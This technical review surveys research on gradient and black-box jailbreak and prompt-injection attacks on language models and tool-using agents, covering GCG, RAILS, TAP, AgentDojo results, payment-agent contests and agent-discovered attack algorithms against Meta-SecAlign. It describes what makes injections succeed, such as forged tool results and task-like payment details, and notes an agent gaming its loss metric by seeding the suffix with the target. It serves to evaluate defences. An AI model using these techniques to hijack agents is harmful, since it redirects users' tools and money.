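GCG optimizes only P(opening), not the other terms. Suppose suffix A produces the opening 90 percent of the time, and a full answer follows in 10 percent of those cases. Suffix B produces the opening 50 percent of the time, and a full answer follows in 60 percent of those cases. Leaving aside answers that begin differently, A succeeds 9 percent of the time and B 30 percent. An attacker who reads the answers would choose B, but GCG selects A because its loss is about 0.1, compared with about 0.7 for B.

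In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured this gap by labelling the answers to 800 GCG attacks on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. About 90 percent of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 usually gave an incomplete, off-topic, unrealistic or sarcastic answer. Attacks with a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more of these other failures, so the overall failure rate stayed above 80 percent. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening into the model's answer, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The models no longer refused outright, but they did not give full answers much more often than under GCG.

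A fixed opening can also make the search harder. Llama 3 usually begins its answers with "Here", while GCG's standard opening begins with "Sure". Dropping "Sure" lowered the loss and made more attacks succeed.

Zhu and colleagues chose response openings for each target model. They had models without safety training draft candidates, then kept those that the target was already fairly likely to produce and that usually led to a full answer. With these openings, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16 to 70 percent, and to 80 percent when GCG could write the whole attack prompt instead of only a suffix. GCG used gradients in all of these tests, so much of its earlier failure came from the openings it was optimizing for.

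A gradient attack can also optimize for the full answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed opening with a reward for harmful answers. It uses a standard reinforcement learning method to estimate the gradient of the expected reward from answers the model generates.

### One text, two tokenizers

A gradient search has another limitation when the attacker uses several source models, because GCG can combine gradients only from models that share a vocabulary. In this made-up example, two tokenizers split the same words differently, with a dot marking each split:

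| Text | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | light · house | l · ight · house |
| greenhouse | green · house | greenhouse |

For model A, changing "lighthouse" to "greenhouse" swaps one token, "light", for another, "green", and the gradient estimates the effect. For model B, the same edit turns three tokens, "l", "ight" and "house", into one. B's gradient has entries for replacing each of those tokens separately, but none for this edit that could be added to A's.

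The losses are easy to combine. The attacker converts the new suffix to text, tokenizes it with each model's tokenizer, and adds up the resulting losses. RAILS uses a weighted sum, giving more weight to models that the attack has not yet broken.

Nurlanov and colleagues compared the vocabularies of six models or model families. On average, 49 percent of one vocabulary's tokens also appear in another, but the share depends on which vocabulary's tokens are being counted. Qwen's vocabulary contains 60 percent of Llama 2's tokens, while Llama 2's much smaller vocabulary contains 11 percent of Qwen's. Llama 3's vocabulary contains essentially all the tokens that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use.

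To test whether a mix of tokenizers improves transfer, they ran RAILS on different groups of open models and tried the suffixes on three commercial ones. These are some of the success rates in percent:

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
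| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |

Adding Vicuna, which shares Llama 2's tokenizer, to Llama 2 changed little. Adding Qwen, which has a different tokenizer, raised success on GPT-3.5 by about 10 points and on Gemini by about 15. This fits the idea that a mix of tokenizers helps, but Qwen also comes from another company and differs in its training data and safety training, whereas Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Any of these differences could have produced the gain.

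Nurlanov and colleagues also point to the increase in success on GPT-4 from 12.2 to 22.0 percent when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2. Tokenizers don't explain this well, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same one and success on GPT-3.5 fell by 22 points. The sample is also small. All the percentages in the table fit a set of 41 requests, so success on GPT-4 would have risen from 5 requests to 9.

As further evidence, Nurlanov and colleagues report that different tokenizers split suffixes into more of the same tokens when the suffixes were optimized on several models. The average overlap was 84.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for suffixes optimized on one model. Most of this small difference comes from Baichuan2, which was neither a source nor a target in these transfer tests. Without Baichuan2, the averages are 88.9 and 87.9 percent.

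Earlier transfer attacks with GCG succeeded on 53.5 percent of requests on GPT-3.5, 19.5 percent on GPT-4 and 12.5 percent on Gemini. With the group that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, RAILS beat GCG on both of those models but reached only 12.2 percent on GPT-4. It beat GCG on GPT-4 only with the group that included Llama 3.

RAILS also had up to 20 attempts per request, which helps more in transfer than in a direct attack. In the test on Llama 2, the classifier had already confirmed that the suffixes worked on that model, so extra attempts added little. Screening on a source model can't show which suffix will work on a different target, so each extra attempt on the target is another chance of success, as with GBDA's repeated samples. The benefit is limited because suffixes from the same search tend to fail together. The commercial models are several generations old (the two GPT versions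 date from November 2023), so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

### Longer suffixes

On Llama 2, Nurlanov and colleagues had the most success with suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens. When they tried suffixes from Llama 2 on GPT-3.5 and Gemini, those with 5 to 20 tokens worked better. They suggest that longer suffixes overfit to the source model's attention patterns or tokenizer.

The winner's curse would produce this pattern. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²² possible suffixes of 5 tokens and about 10²⁷⁰ of 60. The larger space contains better attacks, but also far more strings that happen to work only on the source. Long gibberish may also distract the target from the request, which would lower the attack's success even without overfitting. Measuring the token-forcing loss on both source and target at each length would help separate the two explanations.

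RAILS, which doesn't use gradients, shows the same pattern. Any search that picks strings by their loss on the source model can overfit to that model, even without gradients.

### How good the gradient's ranking is

Cardoso and colleagues tested directly whether the swaps that GCG's gradient ranks highly are the ones that help. They were looking for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, rather than for jailbreaks. They replayed saved GCG runs for 50 features and, at each step, drew 64 new swaps from the gradient's top 1,024.

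The swaps that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly over those ranks, though the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When the researchers drew tokens from the entire vocabulary instead, high-ranked tokens were more likely to help than low-ranked ones. The gradient therefore contains some information, but it does little to predict which tokens on its shortlist will help. It also missed many good swaps. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens improved the prompt, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

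Testing a large batch of swaps at each step can make up for a weak ranking of them. Suppose 1 percent of random swaps improve a suffix, and choosing swaps by gradient raises this to 2 percent. With 10 swaps per step, the chance of finding at least one improvement rises from about 10 to 18 percent. With 512 swaps, it is over 99 percent either way, so the search can make progress without the gradient. Using the gradient may still lead to larger improvements and therefore fewer steps.

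A random search can succeed even when the prompt contains no request. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, optimized sequences of 100 meaningless tokens to produce a harmful opening, using only output probabilities and no gradients. At each step they tried five random replacements for one token and kept the best if it lowered the loss. The attack succeeded for 52 percent of the target openings on Gemma 7B, 62 percent on Llama 2 7B, 64 percent on Qwen2.5 7B and 90 percent on Mistral 7B. These figures are generous because a judge scored answers from throughout each search and the researchers counted the best one. They did not run GCG on the same task, so we can't tell how much faster gradients would have made the search.

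### Where gradients clearly help

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* provides evidence on both sides. The researchers trained a simple linear model to predict the gradient from a source model's internal activations. They used the predictions in GCG and also in attacks that adjust embeddings directly. These are success rates on a public set of harmful requests:

| Attack | Model | True gradient | Predicted gradient |
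|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| GCG | Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps on embeddings | Qwen2.5 3B | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Ten steps on embeddings | Llama 2 7B | 49.3% | 15.4% |

GCG did equally well with the prediction that took less compute, because its forward passes filtered out the bad swaps. An embedding attack follows the gradient without this check, and the researchers suggest that errors in the prediction accumulate from step to step. An accurate gradient is therefore valuable when the attacker can change the input continuously, as with images or soft prompts.

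The GCG result doesn't show that the search would work as well with no gradient information. The linear model was trained on more than 16,000 true gradients, most of them computed at states GCG runs had visited or at small variations of those states. As a check, the researchers tried random suffixes, which succeeded only 5.9 percent of the time on Qwen and 8.1 percent on Llama 2. But these were single random draws without any search, so they are a much weaker baseline than RAILS.

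Guidance also matters when the attacker has to pay for each query. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried to make models output exact strings. An attack succeeds only if the model produces the whole string, so there is no gap between getting the opening and getting the full answer. Their method uses one model to shortlist token swaps, then checks the loss for each shortlisted swap on the target. With Vicuna 7B as the target, the method succeeded on 79.1 percent of the strings when Vicuna 7B also chose the shortlist, and on 38.8 percent when Vicuna 13B chose it. GCG suffixes optimized on the 13B model without querying the target never worked.

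Hayase and colleagues call the gradient "a rather weak signal" but warn that ignoring it makes an already long search longer. They made up for part of this by testing one swap at every position and then concentrating on the position where the swap helped most, which halved the number of queries.

They also attacked a version of GPT-3.5, using Mistral 7B to shortlist swaps and GPT-3.5's own probabilities to choose among them. The attack succeeded on 79.6 percent of the strings within a budget of 10 cents per string, although the starting prompt alone had worked for 28 percent. An attacker can therefore shortlist swaps with one model and check them on another that uses a different tokenizer. OpenAI later restricted access to the probabilities, which makes the attack much more expensive.

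Results from classifiers also favour GCG. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) treat it as a stronger attack than two that don't use gradients, BEAST and random tokens. Training models to resist GCG also protected them against BEAST, while training them on random tokens gave the larger models little protection against GCG. But the random-token attack replaces the entire suffix on every attempt, so it can't build on earlier progress, and BEAST adds tokens but never revises them. Because both also search differently from GCG, comparing them with GCG doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients.

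### What a failed attack proves

The choice of attack can change how safe a model looks. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's reported success rate was 9.0 percent, while RAILS reached 92.7 percent. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 43.9 and 90.2 percent. A developer who ran only GCG would have concluded that Llama 3 was much safer than Llama 2. With RAILS, the two models look about equally vulnerable, and the first successful attack came sooner on Llama 3, after 61 steps on average compared with 173 on Llama 2.

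The gap on Llama 3 doesn't measure the value of the gradient, because the two attacks didn't have equal resources. Nurlanov and colleagues took GCG's figure from earlier work, while RAILS had its selection stage and up to 20 attempts. Zhu and colleagues improved GCG's results by changing only its target openings, which suggests that a poor objective caused much of the failure. Another random search, run inside a long handwritten prompt, reached 95.0 percent on Llama 3, and PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, reached 24.4 percent. GCG's low score therefore reflected how people had run the attack more than how well the model could resist attacks.

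GCG's starting point can matter as much as its objective. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a method that attacks copies of a model saved during its defensive training to find better starting points for attacking the finished model. With the GCG algorithm unchanged, this method reached a success rate of 88 percent, far above the other improved versions of GCG in the comparison. Outsiders rarely have such copies, but the developer does and can use them to test the defence before release.

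A failed attack shows only that one search, with a particular objective and budget, did not find a weakness. Developers can make a failure more informative by running GCG alongside a search without gradients, choosing openings that suit the model, and judging full answers from several points in each search. They should also report the number of attempts and the total computation. Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, even against models trained to resist the attack. Results at several budgets would show whether the success rate has levelled off or is still rising when the test ends.

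## Injected instructions against agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as functions that read a file, send an email or pay a bill. The developer's software runs each call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A prompt injection hidden in one of those results succeeds only if the agent makes the tool call the attacker wants, such as sending an email, and doesn't just agree to it in text.

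Most of the GCG experiments so far scored the text a model produced, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), scores the actions it took. They ran GCG and a black-box attack on the same tasks, then tried the GCG strings on seven other models.

### Scoring what the agent did

The tasks come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank. A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting the day's appointments. In an injection task, the attacker tries to make the agent do something else, such as send a colleague a phishing link. The attacker's text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The first version had 629 test cases, made by pairing every user task with every injection task in the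 same setting.

After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a strong injection might take it over too.

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four injection tasks from each setting, for 20 pairs per setting and 80 in all. They ran each search four times with different random seeds and tried every resulting injection six times, since an agent can behave differently between runs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The main targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

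### Searching over tokens and over drafts

GCG optimizes tokens to make the model begin its response with a chosen target text. Hofer and colleagues used an ordinary sentence in which the agent agrees to the action, rather than the exact tool call, which is a long piece of code that a single wrong character can break. In a smaller test, the attack success rate was about 13 percent with the sentence and 5 percent with the tool call. They left the attacker's goal in plain English and put optimized tokens on both sides of it. In the office setting, this succeeded about 14 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when all the tokens came before the goal and 3 percent when they all came after it.

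The black-box attack is Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, designed for jailbreaks. The version for agents repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes several drafts of the injection.
2. The target agent reads each draft while working on its task and responds.
3. An evaluator model scores each response by how far the agent went along with the attacker's goal.
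4. The search drops the weakest drafts, and the attacker model revises the others after seeing how the target responded.

PAIR, the method that TAP extends, follows a single line of revisions. When Mehrotra and colleagues limited TAP to one new draft at a time, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 48 percent. When they stopped it from dropping weak drafts, its success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but it needed nearly twice as many queries.

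Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 as the attacker model and GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. They ran both GCG and TAP in two versions. The single-task version targets one known pair of tasks. The universal version searches for a wrapper that will work with any goal placed inside it, and tests it on 18 training pairs.

### TAP against GCG

| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | Below 1%, by transfer |
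| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1%, by transfer |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Even without optimization, a plain instruction worked on Qwen about 25 percent of the time in the team chat, 20 percent in the bank and almost never in the other two settings, for an average of about 11 percent. Universal GCG added about 13 points to that average, and universal TAP added about 34. GCG succeeded less often on Gemma than on Qwen, but Gemma also completed fewer of the users' own tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions.

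On GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30 percent of the task pairs within four runs of the search. Its average attack success rate was 4.7 percent, so four single tries could have succeeded on at most 19 percent of the pairs. The 30 percent must therefore include successes from all six trials of each injection, or up to 24 tries per pair. Single-task TAP had nearly the same attack success rate but succeeded on only about 14 percent of the pairs, so its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

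Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap between TAP and GCG to unstable optimization at ordinary computing budgets. GCG tested about 205,000 token swaps in each single-task run, while TAP tried at most about 120 drafts. However, a language model can change the whole argument of an injection in one draft, which would take GCG many separate swaps. The gradient gave no visible advantage. In the chat and office settings, random swaps succeeded about 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ordinary GCG.

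TAP had other advantages, though. It learned from the agent's full response, while GCG's loss covered only an opening sentence. TAP also used GPT-5 to write its drafts. With GPT-5-mini instead, universal TAP's ASR on Qwen dropped from 45.2 to 10.7 percent, well below GCG's 24.1 percent, while single-task TAP's dropped only to 36.6 percent. The ranking of the two universal attacks thus depends on which model writes the drafts. An attacker with gradients can also do better than ordinary GCG, since stronger versions have broken models trained to resist injection.

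GPT-5-mini also sometimes returned refusals instead of injections, and some of its injections included warnings to the target that they were malicious.

The evaluator often marked attacks as successful when the response was promising but the attack was incomplete. On Qwen it identified every real success, but only 52 percent of the attacks it marked as successful had achieved the attacker's goal. On GPT-5 the figure was 29 percent. A study that relied on this evaluator would have reported almost twice as many successes as actually occurred on Qwen and more than three times as many on GPT-5.

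### New tasks on the same model

The universal attacks show how well an injection carries over to new tasks. Both searches used training pairs from the office, chat and bank settings, and neither used the travel tasks. On Qwen, universal TAP's success rate fell only a little on the travel tasks, while universal GCG's fell more. On GPT-5, TAP did at least as well on new combinations of tasks from the three training settings as on the training pairs, but it never succeeded on a travel task.

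Attackers can make an injection that works on many tasks by optimizing it on many tasks, as here, or by optimizing it less. *AnchorRep* tested GCG jailbreak suffixes, each built for one request, on other requests. On Mistral 7B, the suffixes that still had a high loss when the search ended worked on other requests 71 percent of the time, more often than the well-optimized ones. This fits the idea that a long search ties a suffix to the details of one request, although Mistral might have answered some of the other requests without a suffix. On Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, high-loss suffixes worked on other requests less than 1 percent of the time.

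### The same strings on other models

Hofer and colleagues tested transfer between models only with GCG strings built on Qwen3-4B. They used 20 task pairs where the strings had worked against that model at least some of the time.

| Target | Single-task strings | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
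| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

Because of this selection, an attacker who started with all 80 pairs should expect lower rates. Each injection also contains the attacker's goal in plain English, so the larger Qwen models might have followed some of these goals without any optimized tokens. Hofer and colleagues report no baseline without those tokens for the larger models.

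Even so, these strings worked about a quarter of the time on a Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters as the source, whereas Meade and colleagues found no gain when they moved suffixes from the 7B Llama 2 model to the 13B one. Universal strings kept 76 percent of their source-model success on Qwen3-32B, compared with 40 percent for single-task strings, presumably because a string that has to work on many tasks depends less on any one quirk of the source model.

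Hofer and colleagues conclude that the barrier is mainly between model families, because success fell only slowly as the Qwen models grew. But every target outside the Qwen family was a commercial model, and some of these resist injections of every kind. TAP could query GPT-5 directly and still succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, so a transferred string was unlikely to do well. Testing the strings on a lightly defended open model from another company would help separate the effect of family from that of defences. The study also used only one source model, and a string optimized on several families might transfer better.

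### More ways for a string to fail

Attacks on agents face obstacles that a chatbot jailbreak may not. Before a model reads a conversation, software turns it into one sequence with markers around the system's instructions, the user's request and each tool result. A chat template sets the markers and layout, and it differs between model families. GCG optimizes its tokens inside one template. In another family's template, the same string has different markers around it, and the model may respond differently.

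GCG also chooses tokens, but the agent receives text, which the tokenizer splits again. The characters around the attack string can change how it is split. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any swap that produced different tokens after conversion to text and back. They allowed only plain keyboard characters so that the string would pass unchanged through the data formats that tools use. These precautions protect the string on its source model, but another model family's tokenizer may still split it differently.

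The agent must then complete the injected task, which in AgentDojo takes between one and twenty steps and requires tool calls with the right details. If an agent completes each step correctly 80 percent of the time, it will finish a three-step task 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent of the time. GPT-5 often stopped to ask the user for more details, even when the injection included an instruction not to, and the attacker had no way to reply.

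Hofer and colleagues did not measure how much each of these obstacles contributes to failed transfer. TAP's injections largely avoid the first two because their effect depends more on meaning than on exact tokens. On Qwen, text presented as a message from an administrator or the system often worked on the first attempt. Such text mostly failed on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like part of the task, such as payment details in a bill the user had asked it to pay.

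### Readable attacks that also stay put

Attacks in ordinary language should transfer well if unusual tokens were the only problem. In *APort Vault* (2026), Uchibeke tested this with attacks from a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its rules. At the contest's three middle levels, the agent may pay only approved recipients, and an attack succeeds if money goes to anyone else.

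Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks from these levels on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. When the models saw only the attacker's last message, ten attacks succeeded, each on a single model. When they saw all of the attacker's messages in order, 73 attacks succeeded on at least one model:

| Number of models defeated | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| One | 33 |
| Two | 28 |
| Three | 8 |
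| Four | 3 |
| Five | 1 |

No attack worked on more than five of the fourteen models. Based on these counts, an attack that worked on one model worked on any given other model about one time in ten.

In most of these successes, the attacker's message included a forged result from the tool that verifies recipients. This trick worked on seven models, although no single attempt worked on more than five. Conversations also transfer badly because the attacker's messages are replayed unchanged, whatever the new model writes, and this problem is separate from their wording.

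These attacks came from the person talking to the agent, so they are not injections hidden in a document. Each attack was run only once per model in each form of replay, so chance may have affected the results. Uchibeke founded the company whose payment check the benchmark also tests, but the transfer counts come from runs without the check and depend only on where the money went. At the highest level, where the agent's own instructions were to call the payment tool, 13 attacks each worked on 13 models.

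In a larger contest, injections transferred better from resistant models to vulnerable ones than the other way around. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected injections from 464 people and reran 2,679 that had succeeded. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models.

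GCG strings from Qwen3-4B also worked less than 2 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5. The scenarios were different, but readable injections that beat a Qwen model evidently did no better on Sonnet 4.5 than the GCG strings did. Moving from an easy source to a hard target may therefore explain much of GCG's failure outside the Qwen family. Transfer rates were high in the other direction, probably because an injection that beats the hardest target is strong in general. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt a trick from one model to the next, which may have inflated transfer. Many injections also failed when rerun on the same model they had beaten.

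### Results on newer models

The successors to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resist fixed injections well on AgentDojo. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that these injections succeeded in 0.8 percent of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7 percent on Claude Opus 5 and none on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Injections that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's own task succeeded more often, at 13.7 percent per attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32.4 percent within three attempts. The forged payment details that worked on GPT-5 also called for something similar to the user's task.

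Resistance still varies widely between companies and settings. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) tried the same injection on eight agents. It succeeded at most 0.6 percent of the time on GPT-5.6, but between 19 and 67 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used longer tasks in which agents typed commands into a computer. Across 19 models, some of them several generations old, injections succeeded 19.6 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2 to 41.9 percent.

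Transfer can be weak even between two current models from one company. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against GPT-5.6 Terra, and its success rate on that model was 45.0 percent within ten attempts. Without further training, its success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 7.3 percent. The attacker model writes new injections, so reuse of a fixed string does not explain the failure.

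Attackers who can adapt to the target still succeed. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 percent of scenarios. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) goes further than TAP by having teams of agents share notes and their best injections while they search. The swarms successfully attacked models that had looked robust in public tests, and every target was easier to break when the attacking models were more capable.

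## Attack algorithms that carry over when attack strings do not

When an attack string fails on a new model, anyone who has that model's weights can rerun the search and get a different string. *Claudini* tests whether a search algorithm developed on some models also works well on others. The researchers had AI agents improve white-box attack algorithms on three small open models, then ran the best ones on a much larger model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection.

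### Improving algorithms on random targets

The agents had to make a model output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using only a fifteen-token suffix as input. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so a low loss shows that the search itself is good.

In the main run, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 published attacks. In each experiment it studied the results so far, wrote a new algorithm and tested it on five random targets within a fixed amount of computation. It ran 19 experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, then 44 on Llama 2 7B and 37 on Gemma 7B. The researchers switched models whenever progress stalled.

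The best algorithm mainly combined two existing methods. The first, ADC, adjusts a table of token weights by gradient descent, as GBDA does, and gradually concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. The second weakens the part of the gradient that passes through each layer's computation, so the part that bypasses the layer has more influence. An agent based on another model, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination.

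For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a conventional program for tuning numerical settings, to run 100 trials on Qwen for each of 25 published attacks. The loss on the training targets kept falling, but the loss on new targets stopped improving. The best tuned attack, I-GCG, which is derived from GCG, had a loss of 1.41 on the training targets and 2.24 on new ones. The agent's best algorithm had losses of 0.12 and 0.26. Its loss increased more in proportion but was still far lower on new targets. If these losses are averages per token, which seems likely from their size, the model gave each new target token a typical probability of 77 percent with the agent's algorithm and 11 percent with tuned I-GCG.

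Tuning can also overfit to a model. Optuna improved ADC on Qwen, lowering its loss on new targets from 8.62 to 5.24, but the same settings raised it from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2. The agent's algorithm held up better across models, though not on all of them. These are the average losses on new targets:

| Model | GCG | Tuned I-GCG | Agent's best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
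| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B (not used by the agent) | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B (not used by the agent) | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On Llama 2 the algorithm did slightly worse than plain GCG, although the agent had run more experiments there than on any other model. Most of the general improvement came early. The fifteenth version, written when the agent had worked only on Qwen, already averaged 1.88. Later changes helped on Qwen and Gemma 7B but hurt on both models the agent never used. Changing the algorithm's structure therefore seems to have mattered more than practising on several models.

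Gradients appeared more useful in the same comparison than in the jailbreak tests. RAILS, which searches without gradients, averaged 13.01, far worse than GCG with the same amount of computation. In the jailbreak tests, a stripped-down RAILS had matched GCG. This is probably because a chatbot is already somewhat likely to produce an agreeable opening, so random swaps often help, whereas almost nothing makes it more likely to produce ten random tokens.

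### How much came from earlier work

The agents depended heavily on their library of published attacks. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only GCG, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5's best loss was 6.03 with only GCG and 1.06 with the full library. Both agents still had internet access in the GCG-only runs. Claude found one published attack online and downloaded a small model to use with it, while GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings.

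Even Claude, when it started with only GCG, did worse than Optuna had with the published attacks. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm in any run, and most of the progress came from recombining and retuning known parts. They suspect their setup contributed, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test each idea.

GPT-5.5 also found a shortcut. Because the suffix was longer than the target, the search could start from a suffix that already contained the target. This version had the lowest loss on new targets for Qwen, at 0.04, but it did worse than the tuned published attacks in the later prompt injection test. A low loss on random tokens is therefore a useful guide only if the algorithm reached it by searching.

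### A model trained to ignore injections

The final test used Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3. To train it, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025, *Meta-SecAlign*) gave untrusted text its own message type, inserted unrelated instructions into that text, and used DPO to make the model prefer answering the user over following the inserted instruction. They varied the position of the inserted instructions because a model that always saw them at the end learned to ignore whatever came last, including real requests from users.

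*Claudini* optimized a new suffix for each of 50 new requests, all containing an injected instruction to output a fixed word. The best tuned published attack succeeded 82 percent of the time, while the best algorithms from Claude and Kimi each succeeded every time. On the 8B version of the model, Kimi's algorithm succeeded 92 percent of the time and Claude's 84 percent.

The 70B model had looked much more secure in Chen and colleagues' own tests. On requests from the same collection, ready-made injections succeeded 0.5 percent of the time and GCG 47.1 percent, compared with 98.1 percent for GCG on the undefended model. The two studies used different settings, so the increases from 47 to 82 to 100 percent do not exactly measure how much better each attack is.

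The 100 percent figure is also a limited guide to how well real attacks would work. The researchers fed token sequences directly to the model, and some of these may change when converted to text and back. Hofer and colleagues had rejected such sequences in their tests on agents. The attack also only had to make the model output one word, whereas a prompt injection has to make an agent carry out an action with its tools.

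### Transfer of a method

Running an attack algorithm on a source model gives one string, and running it on the target model gives another. The transfer experiments with GCG tested the string from the source model on the target. Here the researchers developed the algorithm on three small models, but they searched for every string they tested on Meta-SecAlign using that model's own gradients.

An algorithm can carry over in this way because it relies on features that most language models share, such as token embeddings, layers and a loss with a gradient, whereas a string depends on how a particular set of weights responds to it. The argument that no source model can guarantee transfer does not rule out M(T) either, because it applies to attackers who learn nothing about how the target handles their string.

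For the same reason, the result isn't evidence about targets whose gradients the attacker can't access. An attacker who can't compute M(T) has to use M(S), and the researchers didn't test any of their strings on a model other than the one it was built on. They state that their methods need gradient access to the target. A better algorithm might produce strings that transfer better, or it might fit the source model more closely and produce strings that transfer worse.

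A developer testing its own model always has access to the target model, so its attack strings don't need to transfer. The developer wants to know whether any input breaks the model, and gradients are one of the best tools for finding one. The cost is modest for a company. Claude's run used a $200 subscription and five data-centre GPUs, though testing the 70B model required larger GPUs.

A success of this kind proves that a weakness exists, but not that an outsider will find it. The developer still has a reason to fix it before someone finds another way to reach it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the gradients may have been a poor guide for the search.

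### When gradients mislead

Researchers ran into this problem with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

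Obfuscated gradients are gradients that a defence makes unusable. A defence can break the gradient with a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed. Or it can pass the input through such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or explodes. In each case the harmful inputs may still exist, but the usual gradient-based search can't find them.

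One of the nine defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to work out which way to change the pixel. Combined with training on attacked images, this defence kept 80 percent accuracy against the white-box attack its designers had used.

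Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding on the forward pass but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 30 percent, compared with 47 percent for a model trained on attacked images without the encoding. For defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

In the original results, images made on a different model had cut the defended model's accuracy to 67 percent, so an attack without the target's gradients did more damage than one with them. An attacker with full access can always use methods that don't need it, so a result like this means that the white-box attack was poor. GCG may also have been a poor attack on Llama 3, where a search without gradients did far better, although GCG's choice of target opening probably explains much of its low success.

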